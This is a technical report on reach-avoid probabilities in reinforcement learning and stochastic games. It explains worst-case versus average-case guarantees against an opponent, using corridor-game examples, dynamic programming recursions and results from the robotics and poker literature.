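# Safe reinforcement learning for reaching a goal and avoiding collision against an adversary: probabilities and guarantees

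## What is a reach-avoid probability, and what does an opponent change?

In a reach-avoid problem, a system that moves step by step has to arrive in one set of states without first entering another. For example, a warehouse vehicle has to reach its loading dock without hitting a worker, or a small helicopter has to settle over a moving car without drifting too far off or flying too fast. The motion is usually partly random, so even a good controller sometimes fails. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the controller succeeds, which makes it a sensible measure of the controller. Control theorists know how to define and compute it for systems whose model they know. When nobody can write the model down, one option is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. This report covers a harder version of the problem, which includes a second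 decision-maker who may want the first to fail.

### The reach-avoid event

A state describes everything that affects what happens next. For the warehouse vehicle, this is its own position and speed and those of the people around it. At each step, the agent (the learner whose success we are assessing) observes the state $x$ and takes an action $a$. The next state is $x'$ with transition probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$. This model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. A policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every possible run.

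In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing $P$. It acts, observes which states follow, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Now choose a target set $G$ (the states that count as reaching the goal), an unsafe set $U$ (the states that count as failure, such as collisions) and a horizon $N$ (the number of steps allowed). No state belongs to both sets. A run succeeds if it enters $G$ at some step within the horizon and has stayed out of $U$ until then. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $x$, the reach-avoid probability is

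$$r^{\pi}(x) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{for some } t \le N:\; x_t \in G \text{ and } x_0,\dots,x_t \notin U \;\big|\; x_0 = x\big).$$

The same number has a second form, which is the more useful one for computation. Let $C$ be the set of states in neither $G$ nor $U$, and let $1_C(x)$ equal 1 when $x$ is in $C$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N} 1_G(x_t)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} 1_C(x_i)\Big].$$

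The product equals 1 only while the run is still undecided, so at most one term of the sum can equal 1, the term for the moment of safe arrival. Later events don't affect the result, so the run still counts as a success if a forklift hits the vehicle a minute after it reaches the dock.

Papers differ on the horizon, the time allowed for reaching the target. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets no deadline, so the system may arrive after any finite number of steps. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses a fixed deadline. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) treats two kinds of deadline. In the first, the system must touch the target by time $T$, and in the second, it must be in the target at time $T$. A vehicle that drives through the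 target and out the far side before $T$ meets the first requirement but can fail the second.

The reach-avoid probability depends on how many steps the robot has. Suppose that at each step the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.3, collides with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps going. The probability is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 with two steps, about 0.69 with five, and 0.75 with no deadline.

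### Safe arrival, collision, and neither

With five steps, the same robot collides with probability 0.23, which leaves 0.08 for runs in which it neither arrives nor collides. Every run has exactly one of these three outcomes if we stop it when the robot first enters $G$ or $U$. Much confusion about "safe" agents comes from forgetting the runs in which the robot does neither.

If a robot avoids collision with probability 0.99, its probability of reaching its goal without a collision could be anything from 0 to 0.99. For example, a robot that stays parked in a corner and is hit by a passing vehicle in one of every hundred runs avoids collision with probability 0.99 but never reaches its goal.

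Some papers correctly report the probability of avoiding collision alone because they study a problem with no goal to reach. In *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013) studied two aircraft on potentially conflicting courses. They computed the starting positions from which one aircraft can stay at least five nautical miles from the other for two and a half minutes with probability 0.99 or more. Their calculation gives neither aircraft a destination. They call the probability of keeping this separation the safety probability. To calculate it, they treat the unsafe set as the target, forbid nothing else, and subtract the resulting reach-avoid probability from 1.

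Agents that stay safe by doing nothing are also a problem in practice. In the freezing robot problem, a robot in a dense enough crowd stops because its planner finds every forward path unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that milder forms of the problem, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection, start at much lower densities. Under a deadline, creeping can prevent the robot from arriving in time just as stopping does. Pan and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect. Their method minimises a running cost subject to a required reach-avoid probability. When they set that requirement to zero for a simulated hopping robot, the trained agent barely moved and very rarely reached the goal.

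The opposite mistake is to count arrivals without checking whether they were safe. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers and tested them on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes. On average, 99.81% of agents reached their goal, 0.44% collided, 0.31% left the road, and 0.14% did none of these things. The figures add up to more than 100% because a collision does not end a run in their simulator, so a car can crash and still reach its goal. If collisions and road departures both count as unsafe, the share that reached their goal safely must be between about 99.1% and 99.4%, which is close to the overall arrival rate only because these drivers rarely crash or leave the road.

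### Adding an opponent

So far, everything outside the agent has followed fixed probabilities. With an opponent in the model, the next state also depends on the opponent's action $d$, with transition probability $P(x' \mid x, a, d)$. This model is called a stochastic game, or Markov game, and Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s. The opponent chooses actions according to its own policy $\sigma$. The reach-avoid event is the same as before, but its probability, $r^{\pi,\sigma}(x)$, now depends on both policies, so a success rate means little unless we know which opponents it refers to.

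The most relevant case for this report is an opponent that tries to make the agent fail. The game is zero-sum because any probability the agent gains, the opponent loses. Much of the learning literature also studies zero-sum games, but over a different quantity. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, a "protagonist" and an "adversary" compete over the protagonist's expected discounted return. A result about that return applies to reach-avoid probability only if the rewards encode the reach-avoid event.

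A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A robot has to get to the far side of a building through the left or the right corridor, and a guard chooses one of the two corridors to patrol. The entries are the robot's probabilities of arriving safely:

| | Guard left | Guard right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot left** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Robot right** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In the terms above, this corridor game has one starting state, a horizon of one step, one target state (the far side) and one unsafe state (a crash), and every failure is a crash. The robot does worse when the guard picks the same corridor. The left corridor is the safest choice if the guard is elsewhere, but the most dangerous if the guard is there too. The table doesn't determine which corridor the robot should take, or specify whether either player sees the other's choice first.

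### Noise, opponents and ignorance

The outcome of the corridor game remains uncertain even after both players have chosen. With the robot on the left and the guard on the right, one attempt in ten still ends in a crash, perhaps because of a wet floor or a bad sensor reading. This kind of uncertainty is noise, which follows a fixed distribution whatever the robot plans. The guard's choice, however, can depend on the robot's plan. *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, 2011) states that when rational agents with competing aims affect the system, as in network security or pursuit and evasion, modelling their actions as random noise is not sufficient.

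The corridor game shows why. Suppose the robot's designers watch the guard for a month and find it nearly always on the right. They model its position as random, with that fixed frequency, and send the robot left, expecting a reach-avoid probability close to 0.9. But the guard had no reason to be elsewhere during that month. Once the robot goes left every day, a guard that wants to stop it moves left too, and the probability falls to 0.2, even if the month's statistics were accurate. A distribution fitted to a rational opponent describes its response to the agent's old policy, and the agent's new policy gives the opponent a reason to change.

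How much this matters depends on whether the other party adapts. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) notes that moving obstacles may wander at random or move deliberately, and reasonably treats the zero-sum game as the natural model when they behave more like a rational opponent than a random process. A pedestrian looking at a phone is closer to a random process. Some experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that other actors cannot be left out of the model. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) blame the brittleness of autonomous machines in shared spaces on designs that ignore other actors or treat them as environmental noise. Racing drones that they had trained alone, with no view of rivals, collided at the first gate with probability 85% when four copies raced together. However,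 those rivals were not trying to cause a crash, and the drones had no model of them, not even a random one, so the argument for modelling rational opponents rests more on logic than on this kind of test.

A system often contains both noise and an opponent. Kamgarpour and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, that has to hover over a ground vehicle. They treat errors in the model and the motors as normally distributed noise, and the ground vehicle's acceleration as the opponent's move, which can take any value up to 0.4 metres per second squared in either direction. For motion along one horizontal axis, they used dynamic programming to compute the starting positions and speeds from which the quadrotor reaches the hover region safely within one second with probability at least 0.8. This probability is over the noise, and the bound holds for any vehicle acceleration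 within the limit.

Ding and colleagues split their aircraft problem the same way. They treat the wind as noise and the other aircraft's choice to fly straight, turn left or turn right as the opponent's move. They model the other pilot as an adversary because the pilot's intent is unknown, not because they assume the pilot is hostile. The resulting probability holds for any of those manoeuvres, but it is pessimistic when the pilot is not trying to cause a collision.

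Not knowing the transition probabilities is a separate problem from noise and from the guard's choices. If the designers estimated the 0.9 in the table from ten trial runs, the true figure could well be 0.7. More runs would make the estimate more accurate, but they would not remove the noise, since a robot with a true success rate of 0.9 still fails one time in ten on average. They also would not prevent the guard from changing policy later.

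The mathematics of an unknown noise distribution can look the same as the mathematics of an opponent, so the two are easy to confuse. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) collects the plausible noise distributions in an "ambiguity set" and lets an imaginary adversary choose from it. The paper then defines a worst-case reach-avoid probability over all the adversary's choices. This probability may be lower than the true one, because real noise doesn't respond to the agent, and an adversary that can switch distributions at each step is stronger than a single unknown distribution. It also gives no protection against a real guard unless the guard's possible moves are in the set.

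### Why a collision penalty sets a different objective

The most common way to train an agent for this sort of task is to reward it for reaching the goal and penalise it for colliding. If the reward is 1 and a collision ends the run with a penalty of $w$, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of safe arrival minus $w$ times the probability of collision. This is a good objective, but it differs from the reach-avoid probability, and the policy that maximises it depends on $w$.

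A robot can take one of two routes to its goal. On the fast route, it arrives safely with probability 0.90 and collides with probability 0.10. On the cautious route, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.01, and in the remaining 0.19 of runs the robot is still waiting at the deadline. The fast route has the higher reach-avoid probability, but it has the higher penalised return only when $w$ is below about 1.1. Above that, the cautious route is better until $w$ exceeds 80, when the best policy is to stay parked (assuming nothing hits a parked robot).

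Published reward functions often penalise crashes too lightly. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) used reward functions from research on learned driving to compare a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. They also calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return. For all nine functions, this risk was at least as high as that of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One function came from work on a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply, but the overall pattern is still hard to excuse. With the simple reward above, the two options are equal when the chance of success is $w/(1+w)$, so a designer who wants the car to stay parked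 unless it succeeds 99 times in 100 needs a penalty of 99.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that if the penalty is raised, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a robot that had to press a button. When the collision penalty was greatly increased, an existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button. In the drone races, Geles and colleagues found that increasing the weight on closeness to rivals made flight slower and safer. They settled on a value at which the drones completed over 89% of the race distance.

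The reach-avoid probability is not the right objective for every purpose, because it treats a crash and a harmless failure to arrive as equally bad. Someone who operates cars among pedestrians will consider a crash worse, and so has reason to limit the collision probability separately, or to accept a penalty for collisions and defend its size. This choice doesn't affect the corridor game, because every failure there is a collision. A robot that arrives with probability $p$ has an expected return of $p - w(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ for any penalty $w$, so the reach-avoid probability and the expected return rank the robot's choices the same way.

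## How does a worst-case guarantee differ from an average over opponents?

Designers who choose to maximise the robot's reach-avoid probability must still decide whether to plan for the most damaging guard they consider possible or for the mix of guards they expect to meet.

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of policies that the opponent may use. The worst-case probability of a policy $\pi$ is the lowest value of $r^{\pi,\sigma}(x)$ that any $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$ can force. The first objective is to make this as high as possible, and the result is the max-min value:

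$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\; r^{\pi,\sigma}(x).$$

The second objective replaces the minimum with a mean, so it needs a probability distribution $D$ over opponents. The quantity to maximise is then the average-case probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\big[\,r^{\pi,\sigma}(x)\,\big].$$

Both objectives average over noise, which $r^{\pi,\sigma}(x)$ already includes, and they differ only in whether they take the worst case or the average over the opponent's policies. A worst-case guarantee is therefore still a probability, usually below 1. For games with a deadline, Kamgarpour and colleagues proved that, under continuity conditions on the model, some agent policy attains the max-min value and some opponent strategy keeps every agent policy at or below that value.

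### The corridor game under both objectives

Suppose the guard goes right 80% of the time. A robot that always goes left succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and a robot that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.46. Going left every day is therefore best on average, but its worst-case probability of success is only 0.20, because the guard may go left.

To maximize its worst-case probability of success, the robot chooses at random, going left 30% of the time. If the guard is on the left, the robot succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55. If the guard is on the right, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Going left 30% of the time makes these two probabilities equal, so the robot succeeds 55% of the time against any guard who can't see its choice in advance.

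The random policy does 21 percentage points worse than always going left against the usual guard, but 35 points better in the worst case. It sends the robot right on seven days in ten, even though the guard is usually there, because meeting the guard in the left corridor is the worst outcome in the table.

The worst-case and average-case objectives are closely related. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, studied an agent that faces one of several environments without knowing which. Either an adversary picks the environment or chance draws it from a known distribution, and it stays fixed for the whole run. They proved that the worst-case value equals the lowest average-case value over all distributions on the environments. In the corridor game, the distribution that gives this lowest value is an even split, where the guard goes right half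 the time and both corridors give 55%.

A high average also limits how bad the worst case can be, but only for opponents that the designers included in the distribution. Bordais and Raskin's argument implies that an agent with an average success rate of 99.9% succeeds at least 90% of the time against any type of opponent that makes up 1% of the population. If it failed against that type more than 10% of the time, those failures alone would exceed 0.1% of all runs.

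### Two compromises

The designers may have partial knowledge of the guard's behavior. If a camera covers the right corridor and the guard has to be there at least 60% of the time, always going left guarantees a success probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. This beats the random policy's 55% and does not reduce the success probability against the usual guard. The guarantee holds only if the guard is in the right corridor at least 60% of the time.

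Alternatively, the designers may have no reliable information about the guard but accept a 40% chance of success in the worst case. The robot can then go left up to 60% of the time, which gives it a 64% chance of success against the usual guard. The table shows the robot's probability of success for each policy.

| Robot goes left | Usual guard (right 80%) | Worst guard who goes right at least 60% | Worst guard of all |
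|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| 60% of the time | 64% | 58% | 40% |
| 30% of the time | 55% | 55% | 55% |

### Narrowing the set of opponents

Most practical methods follow the first compromise and shrink $\Sigma$. The simplest way is to bound the opponent's actions, as Kamgarpour and colleagues did when they capped the ground vehicle's acceleration. A softer way is to penalise the opponent for unusual behaviour. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that trains a simulated car against hostile traffic but penalises the traffic for departing from a model of ordinary driving. A temperature setting controls how strongly training concentrates on the most damaging manoeuvres, and an intermediate value worked best. When the temperature was near zero, the car met only the worst manoeuvre and learned less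 well, probably because the attacker overwhelmed it early in training. When the temperature was high, the attacks were too mild to expose the car's weaknesses.

Another option is to list plausible models and guard against the worst of them. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, did this for environments, but the same mathematics applies if the models differ in the opponent's policy. Their method repeatedly finds the model on which the current policy does worst and improves the policy there. On a grid with obstacles in uncertain places, its worst-case reward was −149, compared with −173 for the best of the policies trained on an even mix of ten models. On another benchmark, however, a policy trained on an even mix of ten models had the better worst case across the full set of 1,600.

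The worst-case probability of success can be much lower if the opponent can switch models during a run. Suppose a robot has to pass two doors, and a guard who blocks a door halves its chance of getting through. One type of guard always blocks the first door and another type always blocks the second. If the guard's type stays fixed, the robot gets through both doors with probability 0.5. If the guard can change type between doors, the worst case drops to 0.25, although no guard of either type could cause this. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this excess caution by fixing the model at the start.

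An agent can also narrow the set of possible opponents by watching. In Bordais and Raskin's example, a player must guess which of two cards appears twice in a three-card deck. After one draw, the best guess is right two times in three, both in the worst case and on average if the two decks are equally likely. With unlimited draws, the player can get as close to certainty as desired by either measure. This works because the deck stays the same, but a guard may change its behavior.

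*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) applies this idea to a robot arm sharing a table with a person. Its method, SLIDE, predicts several ways the person might move in response to the robot's plan. It discards the improbable ones and assumes an adversary can choose any action in the range covered by the rest. The state includes the robot's current beliefs, so the robot can plan for how they will change. SLIDE's protection holds only while the person's next action stays inside the predicted range.

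In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025), a team of pursuers had a separate policy for each known type of evader and a classifier to choose which policy to use. The classifier took a while to recognise the evader's type, and the pursuers did worse against a type they had not trained on.

Tail-risk measures fall between the mean and the minimum. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average result over the worst share $\alpha$ of opponents. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends it for judging agents under attack. An agent with a good mean may fail catastrophically against a few attackers, while the single worst result can be too strict a standard in less critical settings. The paper's tests used 2,328 trained attackers per agent.

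Suppose eight guards in ten always go right and two always go left. For a robot that always goes left, the average over the worst fifth of guards is 20%, and over the worst half it is 62%. The second figure matches the first compromise because the worst half includes all the left-going guards and still goes right 60% of the time. Choosing $\alpha$ is thus another way to choose how far the opponents may depart from the expected mix.

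### Keeping a floor under the worst case

The second compromise has a long history in poker research. As *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts, McCracken and Bowling defined an $\varepsilon$-safe strategy as one whose worst-case result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available guarantee. The 60% policy in the corridor game is 0.15-safe because its worst case of 40% is 15 points below the best guarantee of 55%.

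The restricted Nash response is one way to find such strategies. The agent plans against an opponent who follows a predicted policy with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do the most damage. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the resulting strategy is the best response to the prediction among all $\varepsilon$-safe strategies, for some $\varepsilon$. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), varying $p$ gives the best available trade-offs between gain and exposure. In a game as small as the corridor game, $p$ gives only coarse control. The agent's strategy jumps from going left 30% of the time to always going left when $p$ passes 62.5%, so designers who want a policy in between do better to set the floor directly.

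Larger games can offer a much better trade-off between gains against a particular opponent and worst-case losses. In the corridor game, starting from the 30% policy, every 3 points gained against the usual guard lower the worst-case result by 5 points, at a constant rate. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found a sharply curved trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Against one strongly flawed opponent, a restricted response captured 46% of the possible extra winnings with 6% of the exposure to loss that full exploitation would bring. They assumed an exact model of the opponent.

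Li and Huang's method learns the model during play and checks each new strategy before using it. The check computes the opponent's most damaging reply in the full game and rejects the strategy if its worst-case expected loss, relative to safe play, exceeds a budget. An error in the model can therefore reduce the winnings, but the worst-case expected loss stays within the budget. The check is exact because the game is small enough to search completely, while most robot problems are too large for that.

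### What robustness costs trained agents

By definition, a robust policy can at most match the average-case probability of the best average-case policy. But training rarely finds that best policy, and in several recent experiments robust agents did better in both the average and the worst case.

The ADV-0 experiments used six learning algorithms, with five random seeds each, in simulated traffic built from recorded drives. Cars trained on replayed traffic crashed at a rate of 20.9% in replayed traffic and 37.4% under ADV-0's attacks. Training against ADV-0 lowered these rates to 15.9% and 28.9%, which are still far too high for road use. It probably helped even in replayed traffic because recorded drives contain few dangerous moments, so a car learns little from them about avoiding a crash.

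*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for an opponent that corrupts what the agents see. Four agents navigated a small grid, with 30 episodes in each of 21 attack settings. With ordinary training, the success rate was 95.8% without an attack and 2.5% in the worst setting. Adversarial training raised the success rate in the worst setting to 59.2% and left the rate without an attack essentially unchanged, at 96.7%. The drop from 95.8% to 2.5% is large, although the worst of 21 settings is not a true worst case.

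A policy trained against strong opponents can still do badly against simple ones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone that had learned to chase an agile evader did much worse against simple targets, especially one that hovered. The pursuer had specialised in a hard opponent, but a worst-case guarantee would have to cover every permitted opponent, including a hovering drone.

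### Excessive caution, and opponents who change

Under the reach-avoid objective, a parked robot has a worst-case probability of success of zero, so any route that guarantees more is better. The usual complaint that worst-case planning makes robots freeze or take pointless detours therefore needs qualifying. Standing still becomes as good as any other policy when the designers permit an opponent so strong that every route has a worst-case probability of zero, such as a pedestrian who can sprint into the robot's path from any distance. If the designers also impose a strict limit on collisions, standing still may be the only policy that meets it.

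Pandya and colleagues measured how caution affects performance in 1,000 simulated trials, with no random noise in the arms' motion. A robot that treated the person as an unrestricted adversary reached an object in 97.0% of trials, collided in 1.4%, and took 2.6 seconds on average. SLIDE reached an object in 98.1%, collided in 1.9%, and took 1.9 seconds. Full caution therefore had a modest disadvantage, since the robot was slower and ran out of time in about 16 trials, while SLIDE never did. SLIDE had five more collisions, a difference small enough to be chance. The robot that got stuck most often used a simple safety filter with no plan for reaching the goal safely. It completed 52.3% of trials, collided in 19.1%, and did neither in the rest.

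An average over opponents becomes unreliable when the opponents change, as the guard did once the robot went left every day. The loss depends on the size of the change. Bordais and Raskin proved that when the distribution over environments shifts, the best average-case value shifts by no more than the distribution does. Always going left loses only 7 points if the usual guard drifts from going right 80% of the time to 70%, but it loses 56 if the guard switches entirely to the left.

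Trained agents can do well against one opponent and badly against another. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) had three simulated drones try to net a fourth within ten seconds without crashing. They ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing of pursuers and evader. Pursuers trained against one scripted evader caught it 65.2% of the time, but they caught a strong learned evader only 3.5% of the time, and a pursuer crashed in 84% of those episodes. Pursuers trained on a varied pool weighted towards hard evaders caught the scripted evader 88.1% of the time and the learned one 88.4%. Their lowest rate against any of the five evaders tested was 76.9%, though an evader trained specifically to beat them might lower it further.

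Those evaders did not adapt during a match. Li and Huang tested an adaptive opponent, which played badly until the agent began to exploit it and then switched to the most damaging reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the loss budget and 1.25 without it.

In the corridor game, if the guard has turned against the robot with probability 0.375, always going left and the robust 30% policy both succeed 55% of the time overall. The 30% policy is better on average only when the probability is higher than that. Designers who can defend an estimate of this probability should use it, which means optimising an average over opponents. The worst-case objective is most useful to designers who have no such estimate, or whose opponent would change its behaviour if it learned the estimate.

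## How is the worst-case probability computed when the model is known?

When the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming can compute the max-min value by working backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the robot has succeeded only if it is at its goal. With one step left, its probability of success depends on where that step can take it, and repeating this calculation for each earlier step gives the probability at the start. Control theorists first used this method in this area for problems with noise but no opponent.

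*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) uses dynamic programming to maximise the probability of staying in a safe set for a fixed number of steps. In hybrid systems, continuous quantities such as temperature change alongside discrete modes such as a heater being on or off. In the paper's example, two rooms have to stay between 17.5 and 22°C for ten hours while the temperature outside is 6°C. The controller can heat only one room at a time, and it chooses which every ten minutes. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and selects the wrong mode with probability 0.1. The calculation gives the highest achievable probability of success for every pair of starting temperatures, along with a policy that achieves it. That policy is almost the same at every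 step except the last few.

The heating problem has no goal to reach. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region, still with noise but no opponent. Kamgarpour and colleagues added the opponent in 2011, and Ding and colleagues published the full proof in 2013. The existing theory of stochastic games did not directly apply. Much of it covers payoffs that add up over time, whereas the reach-avoid probability is an expected sum of products. Other results allow more general payoffs, but mostly yield randomised policies for players who cannot see each other's current choice. Kamgarpour and colleagues wanted a cautious guarantee and deterministic policies, which are easier to implement, so they let the opponent see the agent's action before replying.

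### The recursion

In each step, the agent first chooses its action $a$, and the opponent replies with $d$. Both choices may depend on the number of steps left.

Suppose first that both policies are fixed. In the formula for the reach-avoid probability as an expected sum of products, every term after the first contains the factor $1_C(x_0)$, because a run that starts in the target or the unsafe set is over at once. Taking this factor outside the sum leaves the same formula with one step fewer:

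$$r^{\pi,\sigma}_{n+1}(x) = 1_G(x) + 1_C(x)\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a,d)\; r^{\pi,\sigma}_{n}(x').$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps left after the current one, and $a$ and $d$ are the two policies' actions in $x$. With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

Now let the players choose. Write $V_n(x)$ for the max-min value with $n$ steps left. $V_0$ is 1 in the target set and 0 everywhere else, and

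$$V_{n+1}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in G,\\ 0 & \text{if } x \in U,\\ \displaystyle\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a,d)\,V_n(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side is a Bellman operator, a rule that computes a state's value from the values of its possible successors. Applying it once adds one step to the start of the game, so applying it $N$ times to $V_0$ gives the value of the $N$-step game.

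Without the minimum, the formula reduces to the recursion for a system with noise but no opponent. If the agent's action is fixed at $\pi(x)$, so that only the minimum remains, the formula gives the worst-case probability for the policy $\pi$, and the minimising replies form the opponent's best response to it.

### Two corridors in a row

Suppose the robot from the corridor game has to cross two buildings, one after the other, with the same probabilities in each. A crash ends the run. The guard now sees which corridor the robot has chosen before picking one to patrol.

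The calculation starts with the second building. The guard goes whichever way the robot goes, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.2 if it goes left and 0.4 if it goes right. The robot should therefore go right, and the value of standing at the entrance to the second building is 0.4.

Getting through the first building is then worth 0.4, not 1, so every entry in its table shrinks by that factor:

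| First building | Guard left | Guard right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot left** | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.08 |
| **Robot right** | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.16 |

The robot should go right again, and its max-min value for the whole trip is 0.16. A robot that always goes left has a worst-case probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The order of play matters a great deal. If the guard chose without seeing the robot's choice, randomising would give the robot 0.55 in each building and about 0.30 overall.

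In the recursion, the first application of the operator raises the second building's value to 0.4 but leaves the first building's at 0, because the robot cannot cross two buildings in one step. The second application raises the first building's value to 0.16. A third would change nothing, because every run is over after two steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof that the recursion is correct shows that the same number is both a lower and an upper bound on the game's value. It assumes that $V_n$ is the correct value for games with $n$ steps left, then adds one step.

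The agent can choose the action that attains the maximum in the formula and then follow its best policy for the remaining $n$ steps. Whatever the opponent does, the agent then succeeds from the next state $x'$ with probability at least $V_n(x')$, and so from $x$ with probability at least $V_{n+1}(x)$. The opponent can respond to any action it sees with the reply that attains the minimum, and do the same at each remaining step. The agent then succeeds from $x'$ with probability at most $V_n(x')$, and so from $x$ with probability at most $V_{n+1}(x)$. The two bounds are equal, and induction extends the argument to any number of steps.

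The theorem states both bounds together. There are an agent policy $\pi^*$ and an opponent strategy $\sigma^*$ such that, for every other $\pi$ and $\sigma$,

$$r^{\pi,\sigma^*}(x) \;\le\; V_N(x) \;\le\; r^{\pi^*,\sigma}(x).$$

If the opponent departs from its worst-case strategy while the agent follows $\pi^*$, the probability of success stays the same or rises. In the first of the two buildings, it rises from 0.16 to 0.28 if the guard mistakenly goes left. If the agent departs from $\pi^*$ against the worst-case opponent, the probability stays the same or falls. In the same building, it falls to 0.08 if the robot goes left. The theorem gives no bound when both depart. If the robot goes left and the guard mistakenly goes right, the probability is 0.36, but $\pi^*$ does not rely on the opponent making such mistakes. An agent following $\pi^*$ can still take advantage of a mistake after it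 happens, because $\pi^*$ specifies the best action in every state, including the better states that a mistake can lead to.

The theorem assumes that each player's action set is compact (roughly, that it is bounded and includes its own limits) and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. These conditions ensure that a best action and a most damaging reply exist. If a vehicle's acceleration had to stay strictly below a limit, for example, the vehicle might approach the most damaging reply without reaching it. The conditions also ensure that $V_{n+1}$ has an expected value, which the next round of the recursion needs. Without them, a maximum over minima can be too irregular to have one. Finite action sets, like the two corridors, satisfy both conditions automatically.

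Ding and colleagues did not require continuity in the state for the theorem because they wanted the results to cover hybrid systems, whose behaviour can change abruptly when the state crosses a boundary.

They also worked out a one-step example by hand. In one mode of their system, a number $v$ becomes $2v + a + d + \eta$, where the agent's action $a$ and the opponent's action $d$ lie between −1 and 1, and the noise $\eta$ is uniform over the same range. The agent has to bring the number within 1/4 of zero. From any $v$ between 1/4 and 1/2, its best action is $a = -2v$, which cancels the $2v$ term. The opponent then pushes by 1 in either direction, so the next value is uniform over an interval of length 2 with one end at zero. Only a stretch of length 1/4 lies in the target, so the probability of success is 1/8. If the opponent did nothing, the probability would be 1/4. Beyond $v = 5/8$,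 the max-min value is 0 because the agent can no longer cancel enough of the $2v$ term. The value also drops from 1 to 1/8 at the edge of the target, and a coarse grid represents such jumps poorly.

### The quadrotor study

Most systems have no such formula for their value, so designers lay a grid over the states and apply the recursion at each node. Kamgarpour and colleagues did this for the quadrotor that has to hover over a moving ground vehicle. Along one horizontal axis, the state consists of the quadrotor's position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ relative to the vehicle. After a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.1 seconds, these become

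$$x_1' = x_1 + \Delta t\,x_2 + \tfrac{\Delta t^2}{2}\,(g\sin\phi + d) + \eta_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \Delta t\,(g\sin\phi + d) + \eta_2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The agent chooses the roll angle $\phi$ from nine settings between −10° and 10°. The calculation represents the opponent's choice, the vehicle's acceleration $d$, by nine values from −0.4 to 0.4 m/s². The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.04, in metres and metres per second. At full tilt, the quadrotor can accelerate at about 1.7 m/s², roughly four times as hard as the vehicle, so it can usually win this contest if it has enough time and room.

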